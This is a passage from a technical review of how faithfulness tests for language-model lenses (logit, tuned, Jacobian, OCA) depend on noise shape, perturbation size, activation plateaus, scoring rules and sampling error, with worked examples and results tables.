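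There is also no neutral way to pick the top ten directions. Similarly, *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) explains that switching between the Jacobian lens and the R-lens changes the metric for comparing hidden states, but not the hidden states themselves or the vocabulary. Two states that are far apart under one lens can be close together under the other, and different directions stand out.

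Li and Janson also computed a separate basis for each lens, but their comparison is less vulnerable than a top-ten test. Only one of their five families is limited to the top of each lens's list, and the whole basis depends less on the lens than one might expect.

Each basis vector is $v_i = \Sigma^{1/2} r_i$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the hidden states and the $r_i$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Adding up the outer products of all the basis vectors gives

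$$\sum_i v_i v_i^\top = \Sigma^{1/2}\Big(\sum_i r_i r_i^\top\Big)\Sigma^{1/2} = \Sigma$$

If a test used all these vectors equally often at their original lengths, the noise would have the same covariance as the hidden states, whichever lens the basis came from.

For their basis-aligned perturbation, however, Li and Janson divide each vector by its length, which makes the shape of the noise depend on the lens again. Suppose the natural variances in two directions are 9 and 1. The basis vectors for both P and Q are then (3, 0) and (0, 1), which become (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the noise is equally strong in both directions. A lens that reads a third of the first direction plus all of the second has the basis vectors (3, 1)/√2 and (3, −1)/√2. These have equal lengths, so dividing by length preserves the nine-to-one variance ratio of the noise. The same procedure would therefore test this lens with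 differently shaped noise from that used for P and Q.

The simplest remedy is to test every lens on every lens's directions and publish all the scores. In the example, a perturbation along Q's direction would change the model's output but not P's, which would show what P leaves out. P's score there would be zero divided by zero, so researchers would need to agree beforehand to count such cases as failures.

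### Why one lens can win under every family

The OCA lens beat the tuned lens under all five of Li and Janson's perturbation families. This may be only weak evidence that the choice of family matters little in practice, because some pairs of lenses rank in the same order under any noise, and these two may be close to such a pair.

Suppose the model's output depends equally on three directions. One lens reads the first two and another reads only the first. With noise variances $a$, $b$ and $c$, the squared scores are

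$$\frac{a+b}{a+b+c} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{a}{a+b+c}$$

The lens that reads two directions never scores lower, whatever the variances are. Correlations between the directions don't change this, because these traces depend only on the diagonal of $C$.

If keeping the model's own MLPs makes the OCA lens at least as accurate in nearly every direction, it will rank higher under nearly any family of perturbations. We can infer little from this about other pairs, such as a tuned lens and a Jacobian lens, where each may be more accurate than the other in some directions.

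The five families also cover a narrow range of shapes, since none deliberately adds independent noise to features that normally occur together.

### A reversal between the logit lens and the Jacobian lens

The previous section suggested that the logit lens does well when an edit only has to put a word into the output, and that the Jacobian lens does better when later layers have to use the edited concept in further reasoning. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) compared the two lenses on both kinds of edit in Gemma-3-4B-it, an open Google model with 34 layers.

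The prompts gave five worked examples followed by a question such as "Q: France / A:", which the model completes with "Paris". There are two ways to make it answer "Tokyo". A push adds the lens's direction for "Tokyo" to the hidden state at the last token. A swap replaces "France" with "Japan" at the token for France, and the model then computes the capital.

Zahedi and colleagues ran each edit with directions from both lenses. A word's direction was its unembedding row for the logit lens and its lens vector for the Jacobian lens.

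| Edit and measure | Logit lens direction | Jacobian lens direction |
|---|---|---|
| Push: first layer at which 90% of pushes work | 6 to 8 | 22 to 30 |
| Push: success at the logit lens's best layer | 100% | 0–7% |
| Swap: countries and their capitals, layer 20 | 2% | 73% |
| Swap: products and their companies, layer 21 | 16% | 45% |

The logit lens appears to have the better directions if a researcher uses only pushes, but the worse ones if the researcher uses only swaps on these two tasks.

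Zahedi and colleagues found the same advantage for Jacobian swaps on two-hop questions. When a question asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they swapped "Texas" for "California" at the token for Dallas to change the answer. Across 40 such pairs of American cities, the swap succeeded 92 percent of the time with the Jacobian direction and 38 percent with the logit lens direction. For cities around the world, the rates were 98 and 25 percent.

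Their explanation matches the one suggested in the previous section. A perturbation at the last token reaches the output almost unchanged, while the Jacobian direction works best when the model still has to use the word at later tokens.

The two lenses also have different directions for the same word, especially in the early layers. Over 203 words, the average cosine similarity between a word's two directions was 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20 and 0.79 at layer 33. So in the early layers, the lenses are a little like P and Q, which read perpendicular directions.

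But this isn't a clean test of the formula. Moving an edit from the country's token to the last token changes how the model responds ($B$) as well as the perturbation. The pushes were also as long as the hidden state, while the Jacobian swaps moved it by only 1 to 5 percent of its length. And a swap exchanges only the amount of the old word that the lens measures in the hidden state, so the logit lens swaps may have failed partly because they were too small.

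*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) compares two lens directions at the same perturbation size. The researchers showed a picture of a dog to the language model GLM, using a vision adapter that lets it process images. They added a direction for "cat" at the image's token positions, always at 20 percent of the hidden state's length. With the Jacobian direction, the logit for "cat" overtook the logit for "dog" in 22 to 24 of 24 cases. With the unembedding row, which is the logit lens direction, this happened in at most one case.

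So the Jacobian direction can rank higher with a simple addition and with both edits at the same size. Together with the pushes on Gemma, this suggests that the position of the edit accounts for much of the reversal, although the experiments used different models. Position also mattered within the GLM experiment, where adding the Jacobian direction at the question's text tokens never changed the answer. The model mattered too. On three smaller Qwen3 models, the same edits changed at most one answer in twelve at any strength.

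The choice of concepts can also affect the comparison. Zahedi and colleagues tried swaps on antonyms and on English–French translation, and swaps along either lens's direction succeeded no more than 7 percent of the time. The hidden states did contain the information, because copying the whole state from a prompt containing the new word worked 80 to 88 percent of the time. But the Jacobian lens couldn't read most of these words at their own tokens. It ranked them about 200th at layer 4, whereas it ranked a country's name first or second from layer 1.

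Words with many meanings ranked lowest, possibly because the Jacobian is averaged over contexts, which keeps only a word's consistent effects. The Jacobian lens would score far higher than the other lenses on a test made up of country names, but all the lenses would score about the same on antonyms.

These results show that the ranking of two widely used lenses can reverse, but not that reversals are common. Nearly all the evidence comes from one model, though a small pilot on a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model found the same pattern. The *R-lens* ablations described earlier are too small a test to add much. Nobody appears to have compared two lenses at the same position with the same output change while varying only the shape of the noise.

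### Features that normally occur together

The shape of the noise matters most for a lens that reads $v$ when the model uses $u$. Suppose both features have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 on ordinary text. With noise drawn from the covariance of the data,

$$A = (0\;\;1), \quad B = (1\;\;0), \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the formula gives an agreement of 0.9. With independent noise, the off-diagonal entries of $C$ are zero and so is the agreement.

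The choice of noise can also reverse the ranking of two lenses. A second lens might read $u$ correctly but add some unrelated signal of its own, so that its agreement with the model is 0.8 under both kinds of noise. The lens that reads the wrong feature would then rank above it under data-shaped noise, by 0.9 to 0.8, but below it under independent noise, where the wrong-feature lens scores 0.

Independent noise is better at exposing this flaw, but it can produce hidden states unlike any the model encountered in training. On ordinary text, the difference $u - v$ has a standard deviation of 0.45. Independent noise with a variance of 1 in each feature changes that difference by an amount with a standard deviation of 1.41, about three times as large. The noise becomes less realistic as the correlation $r$ between the two features rises, because the ratio of these standard deviations is $1/\sqrt{1-r}$,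 which is 10 when $r$ is 0.99 and 32 when it is 0.999.

Unrealistic states can make a good lens look bad. Suppose the model gives "yes" a logit of $2u$, plus a large extra amount whenever $u$ and $v$ differ by more than 2. If both features are normally distributed, a gap that large occurs on about one ordinary text in 130,000. Independent noise would produce one in about 18 percent of draws, and a lens that shows $2u$ would be wrong in all of them, even though it is right on practically every real text.

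*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that common interventions push hidden states away from their natural distribution. Sometimes this is harmless because the difference doesn't affect later layers, but at other times it activates "hidden pathways" that can mislead researchers about how the model normally works. The paper reduced the problem by training interventions to keep hidden states close to natural ones, but only in simple settings, and it offers no general method for telling harmful cases from harmless ones.

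Measuring the distance from natural states doesn't solve the problem either. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that the distance is large in both harmful and harmless cases.

### The same dispute in feature attribution

Researchers who explain predictions by their inputs have argued over the same choice for years. Many use Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a prediction among the input features by comparing predictions made with and without each one. To leave out a feature, they can either set it to a baseline value or average the prediction over the values the feature usually takes given the others.

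*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of these methods, notes that the two approaches agree only when the features are independent. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommended forcing the value in almost all cases, because averaging over usual values confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland took the opposite view for risk management, arguing that forcing a value tests the model at points that never occur in the data.

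Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice depends on the purpose. An explanation can be true to the model, describing how the model uses each feature, or true to the data, describing which features carry information about the outcome. They tried both approaches on credit risk and on a biological discovery problem, and a different approach did better in each.

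By that reasoning, a test of faithfulness should be true to the model, which favours independent noise. A lens's KL divergence from the model is already a good measure of how the lens behaves on ordinary text.

A researcher can also mix the two kinds of noise. Replacing a tenth of the data-shaped noise with independent noise would lower the agreement in the example from 0.9 to 0.81, while a lens that reads $u$ would stay at 1. The noise in $u - v$ would be about 1.4 times its natural standard deviation. Running the test with several mixtures would show how quickly a lens's score falls as the correlations weaken. A lens whose score falls steeply needs closer study, but the fall doesn't prove that it reads the wrong feature, since a lens that ignores a low-variance direction can lose agreement in the same way.

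Reducing all the noise would also keep the hidden states closer to natural ones, but models may hardly respond to small changes within regions called activation plateaus.

### Deletion and spoofing

Inside a network, researchers can rarely avoid unrealistic states by changing a feature only to values that fit the rest of the hidden state. Li and Janson explain that a neuron's value can usually be recovered from the other neurons in its layer, so requiring it to fit them leaves almost no room to change it.

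They propose a different distinction, between two ways that replacing an internal value can damage a prediction. Deletion removes information the model was using. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which either makes the model process the text as if it were a different one or conflicts with what the rest of the model has computed.

Suppose a model answers "yes" with certainty to one text and "no" with certainty to another, and depends entirely on one component to tell them apart. If a researcher removes the component's information, the model should give each answer a probability of 50 percent, for a KL divergence of 0.69 nats. If the researcher instead inserts the component's value from the other text, the model gives the wrong answer with certainty, and the divergence is infinite. The inserted value is realistic, so staying close to natural states doesn't prevent spoofing.

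Li and Janson separate the two effects by using the best constant as the replacement, as in the OCA lens. This constant carries no information about the particular text, so it removes as much information as any other uninformative replacement. If another such replacement does more damage, the extra damage must come from spoofing.

They compared several replacements across GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, using the indirect-object task. In this task, the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John".

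| Replacement value | Average change in the output (nats) | Damage from the best constant as a share of this damage, median component | Rank correlation with the changed-names method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11% | 0.59 |
| Value from a random other prompt | 0.0559 | 18% | 0.83 |
| Average value | 0.0405 | 33% | 0.83 |
| Best constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.91 |
| Value from the same prompt with changed names | 0.0296 | 89% | 1 |

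Researchers test lenses with mean ablation, which replaces a component's value with its average, and resampling, which replaces it with the value from another prompt. For the median component, spoofing accounted for about two thirds of the damage from mean ablation and about four fifths of the damage from resampling.

The last row is a method that other researchers designed for this task. It changes only the names in the sentence, which limits the conflict with the rest of the prompt. Li and Janson compare the other methods with it because it should be one of the better measures of deletion. Setting components to zero agrees with it only loosely, so the choice of replacement alone changes which components look important. Li and Janson measured this for parts of a model, not for lenses.

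Spoofing could also affect the comparison of lenses. When a researcher inserts ten directions from another text, the inserted values may conflict with the rest of the state and make the model's later layers behave strangely. A tuned lens only multiplies the new state by its matrix, but the OCA lens shares the model's later MLPs, so it can reproduce some of that strange behaviour and score higher for it, which isn't what most people want from a lens.

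Despite these findings, Li and Janson's lens tests set directions to their averages, not to the best constants. Repeating the tests with the best constants would show how much of the tuned lens's poor score comes from spoofing. The effect may be smaller than the table suggests, because a single direction in the hidden state carries less information than a whole attention head or MLP, and the table's figures come from one narrow task. However, Li and Janson acknowledge that the best constants might bring out a mechanism the model doesn't normally use, although they think a model is unlikely to have many such mechanisms.

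### Removing a feature and adding to it

Removing a direction can also give a different result from adding to it. Suppose a model stores the same fact in two numbers, $u$ and $w$, and computes the logit for "yes" as twice the larger one. A lens computes that logit as $2u$. If both numbers are 1 and we set $u$ to zero, the lens's logit falls from 2 to 0 but the model's stays at 2, so the lens fails the test. If we instead raise $u$ to 2, both logits rise to 4 and the lens passes.

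This kind of redundancy appears to be common in language models. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind a chatbot's assistant persona, argues that removing a feature understates its role, because a model can recover the same information from another token. The study therefore adds and subtracts each feature and checks which behaviours become stronger or weaker. It acknowledges that these edits create unnatural hidden states, so it draws conclusions only from the direction and consistency of the effects, not their size.

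A lens that reads one copy of a redundant fact would tend to do badly in mean ablation and well in a test with additions, while a lens that reads the larger of the two copies would do well in both. Belrose and colleagues partly avoided the problem by removing a direction at every token position at once, but that doesn't help if the second copy lies along a different direction.

### Searching for the worst perturbation

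Researchers could search for the perturbation on which a lens does worst, instead of choosing one family of perturbations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses this idea to test a method that splits a model's weights into components and predicts which ones the model doesn't need for a given text. If the predictions are right, removing any combination of the unneeded components, fully or partly, should leave the output the same. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the researchers draw some at random and find others by gradient ascent, which adjusts the removals step by step to change the output as much as possible.

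A similar search for lenses would look for the noise shape that gives the lowest agreement for a fixed change in output. If the noise variances in the two directions can take any values between 1 and 9 that add up to 10, P and Q both have a worst score of 0.32, while a lens that read both directions would score 1. A favourable choice of noise could then no longer make P or Q look better than the other.

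Such a search would have to limit how far the noise can depart from the natural variation of the hidden states. Otherwise, it would probably find states so strange that every lens fails on them.

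## How large the perturbation should be and how agreement is scored

The size of the perturbation can change a lens's score, and even which of two lenses ranks higher, because language models often barely respond to small changes to a hidden state but respond sharply to larger ones. If the lens and the model both responded in proportion to the perturbation, its size wouldn't affect the scores.

### Why researchers set a budget

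The simplest rule, making every perturbation the same length, can produce very unequal effects. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated hidden states towards many directions. The resulting KL divergence was up to about 70 times as large for the most sensitive direction as for the least sensitive.

A family of insensitive directions might change the output so little that rounding errors hide the effect. Many models run in bfloat16, a number format that rounds values between 16 and 32 to the nearest 0.125. For logits in that range, rounding two runs independently can produce a divergence of about 0.001 nats even if nothing else differs. If a perturbation's real effect were 0.0001 nats, a perfect lens could get a direction similarity near zero, because that score gives a tiny change as much weight as a large one.

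With an output-change budget of 0.2 nats, the average change is more than a hundred times the rounding error.

### When the size makes no difference

When the noise is small, its size cancels out of both scores, as it did in the previous section's agreement formula. A budget of 0.02 nats would therefore give the same two scores as a budget of 0.2 nats. Doubling the noise doubles the logit changes of both the lens and the model, which leaves the direction similarity the same. It also quadruples both KL divergences, which doesn't affect the correlation between them.

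The budget matters only if the lens or the model responds nonlinearly. For example, suppose changes of $u$ and $w$ in the hidden state change the model's logit for "yes" by $u + w^3$. One lens reads $u$ and another reads $w$. If $u$ and $w$ are independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the correlations between the lenses' logit changes and the model's are

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 15\sigma^4}} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{3\sigma^2}{\sqrt{1 + 15\sigma^4}}$$

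| Standard deviation of the noise | Lens that reads $u$ | Lens that reads $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The ranking reverses at a standard deviation of about 0.58, although the shape of the noise does not change. A result at one budget therefore applies to other budgets only if the response is close to linear. Li and Janson used a budget of 0.2 nats throughout. Repeating their test at 0.05 and 0.5 nats would show whether the scores depend on the budget.

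### Activation plateaus

There is good evidence that real models respond nonlinearly to perturbations. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) ran GPT-2 Small on ten-token extracts from web pages. They took the hidden state at the last token, early in the model, and rotated it towards random directions while keeping its length fixed. The output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started from a random vector instead of a real hidden state, the output began to change immediately. The flat region around a real hidden state is called an activation plateau.

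Models newer than GPT-2 behave similarly. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, tested OLMo and Qwen2 models with up to 7 billion parameters. They moved the hidden state in 50 steps from its value on one prompt to its value on another. Across a thousand pairs of unrelated prompts, the output typically stayed near its starting point, then jumped, then levelled off. The jump was sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training, while models with random weights responded almost linearly.

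The response was also close to linear between prompts with similar meanings, such as two sentences that differed only in whether a book gave off a cloud of "mist" or "dust". So even within one model, a linear approximation can work well for some perturbations and badly for others of similar size.

In *Activation Plateaus* (2025), Shinkle and Heimersheim traced the effect to the MLPs. When they held the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large constant, the plateaus disappeared, but holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. The plateaus became flatter, and the jumps between them steeper, with more layers between the perturbation and the measurement.

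Of the lenses described so far, only the OCA lens keeps the model's MLPs, so only it can reproduce plateaus that form in them. A budget large enough to push hidden states off their plateaus might therefore favour the OCA lens more than a very small budget would.

Comparisons between layers are also harder to interpret. Li and Janson used the same budget at every layer, but the model probably responds less linearly to noise at early layers than at late ones. A linear lens could therefore score worse at early layers even if it read the right directions there.

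### Sensitive directions

Plateaus are wider in some directions than in others. Heimersheim and Mendel measured how far they had to rotate a hidden state before the KL divergence passed 0.5 nats. They needed a smaller rotation towards the hidden state from another text than towards a random vector with a realistic mean and covariance. Noise equally strong in every direction had much less effect than either.

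One proposed explanation is that a real hidden state contains at most a few hundred features, so moving another hidden state towards it concentrates the change in those features. A random vector spreads the change over thousands of features, and the model can suppress each small part.

But moving from $h$ towards another state $h^*$ means adding $h^* - h$, which also removes some of the original state. Lee and Heimersheim, whose *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* supplied the stricter baselines mentioned earlier, repeated the experiment on about 2 million tokens with directions that didn't subtract the original state. The gap between real and realistic random directions nearly disappeared. Heimersheim has since expressed less confidence in the original result.

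Their experiments also include a real case where the ranking depended on perturbation size. They compared sparse autoencoders by moving hidden states towards the autoencoders' imperfect copies of them. For autoencoders trained to preserve the model's output, using fewer active features had opposite effects for short and long perturbations. The output changed little up to a length of about 50 and then changed rapidly. For comparison, two real hidden states at that layer are about 82 apart on average.

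### The dose-response test

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first compared contrastive directions with random ones in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B. They made the contrastive directions by averaging the difference between hidden states on matched prompts, such as the same sentences in English and Mandarin. Rotating a hidden state along these directions took it off its plateau at much smaller angles than rotating it along random directions. Sparse autoencoder directions behaved much like random ones.

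The output text began to change at about the same angle at which the hidden state left its plateau. Ferreira da Silva reports that the Mandarin direction worked best in Qwen 3 at about 20 degrees, when roughly 80 percent of the output tokens were in Mandarin.

The dose-response test checks whether the model responds more to two individual directions than to mixtures of them. Sensitivity to a direction isn't enough to show that the direction is special to the model, because any smooth function responds more in some directions than in others.

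1. Take a hidden state at the last token of a short prompt, at layer 2 in the main experiment.
2. Rotate it towards one direction until the hidden state at the second-to-last layer has changed by a set amount. This gives the plateau-breaking angle for that direction.
3. Do the same for a second direction at right angles to the first, and for mixtures of the two.
4. For each mixture, divide the amount of each direction at the breaking point by the amount needed when using that direction alone. Call the results $x_1$ and $x_2$.
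5. Find the exponent $p$ that best fits

$$x_1^p + x_2^p = 1$$

If $p$ is 2, an even mixture breaks the plateau at the same rescaled size as either direction alone. If $p$ is greater than 2, the mixture has to be larger by a factor of $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$. The increase is about 5 percent for $p = 2.3$ and approaches 41 percent as $p$ grows.

The results for Gemma 2 9B were:

| Directions | Mean $p$ | 95% confidence interval |
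|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Found by searching for a large effect on later layers | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Average differences between unrelated hidden states | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The contrastive result held in five other models, and also when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured KL divergence instead of the change in a late hidden state. As they gradually rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, $p$ fell steadily to 2.

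The sparse autoencoder directions look special here, although they looked random in the earlier comparison. The two results are compatible because step 4 removes any difference in how sensitive the model is to each direction. The two experiments also chose their autoencoder features differently.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret a high exponent as a sign of error correction, in which the model responds to its own features but suppresses noise spread over many of them. They acknowledge that plateaus could have another cause. A high exponent also isn't enough to identify a feature, since a search for directions with high exponents found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

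Ferreira da Silva later applied the test to Jacobian lens directions in Qwen3.6-27B, using 100 pairs of directions for Chinese words at layer 36 of 64. The lens directions showed no sign of being privileged over their mixtures, while contrastive directions did. Ferreira da Silva took this as a reason to trust the lens less, but also to trust the test less because the lens does well in other experiments.

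Both conclusions are reasonable. The exponent doesn't directly measure faithfulness, since calculating it doesn't involve comparing the lens's output with the model's. A modest misalignment between a direction and a real feature could also hide the feature. In a small network with known features, the exponent fell from 3–3.4 to 2.3–2.6 when the directions had a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the features, and the exponents in large models start much lower.

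The test needs pairs of word directions that are nearly at right angles, and only one English pair met the original threshold. The result may therefore not apply to the English country and animal names that Gurnee and colleagues used in their successful swaps.

### What equal budgets mean for the length of the noise

The noise length needed to reach a budget is inversely proportional to the square root of the model's sensitivity, by the calibration formula given earlier. If the model were 70 times as sensitive to one family of directions as to another, noise along the second family would need to be about 8.4 times as long.

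Suppose the sensitive family reaches 0.2 nats with a typical length of 5. The other family would need a length of about 42 to change the output equally, roughly half the distance between two real hidden states in the GPT-2 Small experiments. It would therefore move the hidden state far from its original value, while the sensitive family would keep it close. The square-root rule is only a rough guide, because noise in an insensitive direction may have almost no effect until it is long enough to leave a plateau.

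The same problem can arise between two lenses. In a basis-aligned perturbation, each lens has its own basis, so the same budget can produce longer noise vectors for one lens than for the other. The lens with longer noise may be tested on more unusual hidden states, and the model's response may be less linear. Researchers could report the typical noise length beside each score, as a fraction of the distance between real hidden states.

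An equal budget for a whole family also doesn't mean an equal budget for each direction in it. Suppose a family has ten equally likely directions, one of them 70 times as sensitive as each of the other nine. With a budget of 0.2 nats, the small-noise formula gives an average change of about 1.8 nats along the sensitive direction and 0.025 along each of the others. The sensitive direction accounts for 89 percent of the total change.

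### Average and per-example budgets

Li and Janson's budget is an average over texts as well as noise draws. A plateau can make that average misleading. The output might change by 0.01 nats on 90 percent of texts and by 1.91 nats on the other 10 percent, which also averages 0.2. Most texts would be on their plateaus and a few would be far beyond them, with hardly any near 0.2 nats.

Magnitude correlation averages the KL divergences over texts before computing the correlation, so the few texts with large changes dominate the score. Direction similarity counts every text equally, including those where the model's output barely changes and the direction of the change may mean little.

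An alternative is to adjust the noise separately for each text and direction until the output changes by exactly 0.2 nats, so that every example tests an output change of the same size. But the noise vector may need to be extremely long when the model is confident. With two possible tokens, the output's sensitivity to a change in their logits is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of one of them. This product is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.001 when the model is 99.9 percent sure. By the small-noise formula, the text with the more confident prediction needs noise about 16 times as long.

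Per-example budgets also take more computation, since finding the right length might need ten runs of the model's remaining layers for each example. And because the model's change is the same size for every example, magnitude correlation is undefined.

A compromise is to set a separate budget for each direction, using the median over texts. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim set their thresholds in a similar way. They first tried one threshold for every direction, but the least sensitive directions never reached it and the most sensitive crossed it at tiny angles. They then set a threshold for each pair of directions and took the median response over 30 prompts. The scale of the response varied a lot between prompts, but this variation mostly cancelled out when they compared directions on the same prompt.

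### How a shared noise scale inflates magnitude correlation

The section on calibrated noise gave a formula for how the random size $Z'$ raises magnitude correlation when the sensitivities of the lens and the model are unrelated. Extending the formula to partly related sensitivities shows how to correct for this increase.

For small noise, the KL divergences of the lens and the model are proportional to $Z'^2a$ and $Z'^2b$, where $a$ and $b$ are their sensitivities to the direction drawn, rescaled to have a mean of 1. Suppose $a$ and $b$ each have variance $s^2$, and the correlation between them is $\rho$. The covariance of $Z'^2a$ and $Z'^2b$ is then $3(1 + \rho s^2) - 1 = 2 + 3\rho s^2$, and the variance of each is $3(1 + s^2) - 1 = 2 + 3s^2$. The magnitude correlation is therefore

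$$\frac{2 + 3\rho s^2}{2 + 3s^2}$$

With $s^2 = 0.5$, a lens whose sensitivities are unrelated to the model's ($\rho = 0$) would score 0.57. A lens that was most sensitive exactly where the model was least ($\rho = -1$) would still score 0.14. A score of 0.8 would correspond to a true correlation of only 0.53. Researchers who measured the spread of the sensitivities could use this formula to correct published scores if the noise was small enough.

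Projections don't use $Z'$, but a similar problem can affect them. Removing a direction changes the hidden state more if the state varies a lot along it, and this raises the divergences of both the lens and the model. If these natural variances, rescaled to have a mean of 1, have a variance of $t^2$ across directions and are independent of the sensitivities, a lens with unrelated sensitivities scores

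$$\frac{t^2}{t^2 + s^2 + t^2s^2}$$

With $t^2 = 10$ and $s^2 = 0.5$, this is 0.65. The "rogue dimensions" described earlier may raise the rank correlations from causal basis extraction in the same way.

The most direct remedy for random perturbations is to calibrate the perturbation size separately for each direction, so that the model's output always changes by 0.2 nats. The test then needs a different score, such as how much the lens's own change varies across directions. The lens's sensitivities match the model's if its KL divergence is always about 0.2 nats, but not if it is 0.02 nats along some directions and 1 nat along others. Comparing the lens's KL divergence with 0.2 nats would also reveal the problem with the lens mentioned earlier that is ten times too sensitive to every direction.

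### KL divergence, log-ratio similarity and top-token agreement

The scores also depend on how researchers compare the change in the lens's output with the change in the model's output. They can compare the sizes of the changes using KL divergence, compare their directions using the log-ratio (Aitchison) similarity, or check whether the lens and the model end up with the same top token. A different lens can score best under each method.

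In the following example, the model and all three lenses start with probabilities of 0.50 for "dog", 0.40 for "cat" and 0.10 for "fish". The same perturbation then changes these probabilities as shown.

| | "dog" | "cat" | "fish" | KL divergence (nats) | Similarity to the model's change | New top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.051 | 1 | "cat" |
| Lens A | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.004 | 1.00 | "dog" |
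| Lens B | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.049 | −0.99 | "dog" |
| Lens C | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.175 | 0.43 | "cat" |

Lens B's change is closest in size to the model's, but in almost exactly the opposite direction. Lens A has the best similarity, but its change is far too small. Only lens C has the right top token, although it wrongly more than triples the probability of "fish".

Top-token agreement is the easiest rule to understand, and Gurnee and colleagues used a version of it to score their swaps. But the result depends heavily on how close the top two tokens were before the swap. A swap that raised the right answer's probability from 1 to 40 percent could count as a failure, while one that raised it from 49 to 51 percent would count as a success.

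Log-ratio similarity is the best of the three choices for a general test of faithfulness because it would rule out lens B. It needs to be paired with a measure of size, since lens A would otherwise get a perfect score.

In practice, the rules may disagree less often than this example suggests. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied circuits, which are small parts of a model that researchers select to explain one behaviour. They measured the KL divergence between the circuit and the model, and the share of inputs on which their answers differed. The two measures were highly correlated in all their experiments. But Lee and Heimersheim found that, for one type of sparse autoencoder, the reversal between short and long perturbations disappeared when they measured the change in a late hidden state instead of the KL divergence.

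### Sampling error

Faithfulness scores are estimated from a limited number of texts and perturbations, so a small difference between two lenses may be due to chance. In circuit research on GPT-2 Small, Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of each connection on individual inputs and found that the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. A common gradient-based approximation increased the standard deviation relative to the mean, often making it larger than the mean.

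They then resampled the dataset 100 times and searched for a circuit each time, using GPT-2 Small and two versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Averaged over the models and three tasks, two circuits from different resamples shared 56 percent of the connections that appeared in either one (a Jaccard index of 0.56). The circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 44 percent of inputs.

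In another experiment on GPT-2 Small, Méloux and colleagues added noise to the token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input, at nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The circuits they found depended on the amplitude, and the overlap between circuits varied most at around 0.2. This amplitude is unrelated to the budget of 0.2 nats, which refers to the effect on the model's output. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing a range of noise levels and reporting how much the results change under resampling.

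A lens's faithfulness score should be more stable than a circuit. Finding a circuit involves choosing which connections to keep, so a small change in an estimate can add or remove one. Computing the score involves no such choice, but the score still averages effects that vary between texts.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a way to calculate how many tests are enough. The score must be an average over a stated set of inputs and a stated set of interventions, so changing the strength of the interventions changes the claim that the score supports. If the score has fixed limits, the number of independent tests needed is at most

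$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the acceptable chance of error and $\varepsilon$ is the margin of error as a fraction of the score's range. Direction similarity runs from −1 to 1, so a margin of 0.05 is a fortieth of its range. With 95 percent confidence, this requires about 2,950 independent pairs of text and perturbation. Testing many perturbations on the same few texts wouldn't count, because the results wouldn't be independent.

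The formula assumes that researchers choose the number of tests in advance. If they check the score as they go and stop when it looks good, the real chance of error is higher. Asiaee therefore also provides intervals that remain valid however often researchers check them. A version that accounts for the observed variance needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in experiments on image-recognition networks and GPT-2 Small. Some apparent differences between methods in those experiments were too small for the data to support.

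These guarantees don't cover magnitude correlation, which isn't an average of separate scores, or raw KL divergence, which has no upper limit. For magnitude correlation, researchers could resample both the texts and the perturbations and recompute the score each time. They should also test both lenses on the same texts and perturbations and calculate the uncertainty of the difference between their scores directly, because much of the variation from cases that are hard for both lenses then cancels out.

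## Whether the next-token output is the right thing to compare with

Most tests so far compare a lens's prediction with the model's prediction of the next token. This comparison suits a tuned lens, because Belrose and colleagues trained it to match that prediction. It suits a Jacobian lens less well, because Gurnee and colleagues built it to name the words that a hidden state disposes the model to write, immediately or later in the text.

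The two aims conflict on a prompt like "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is". The model seems to represent "Mars" partway through and then answers "red". A lens that shows "Mars" in the middle layers gets the output wrong, but it gives a researcher more information about how the model reached its answer than a lens that correctly predicts "red" there.

### Evidence that tuned lenses skip ahead

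Gurnee and colleagues argue that tuned lenses "skip ahead" to the output and miss the steps in between. On the Mars prompt, their tuned lens showed "red" from 38 percent of the way through the model on. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but before the 58 percent mark it showed only word fragments.

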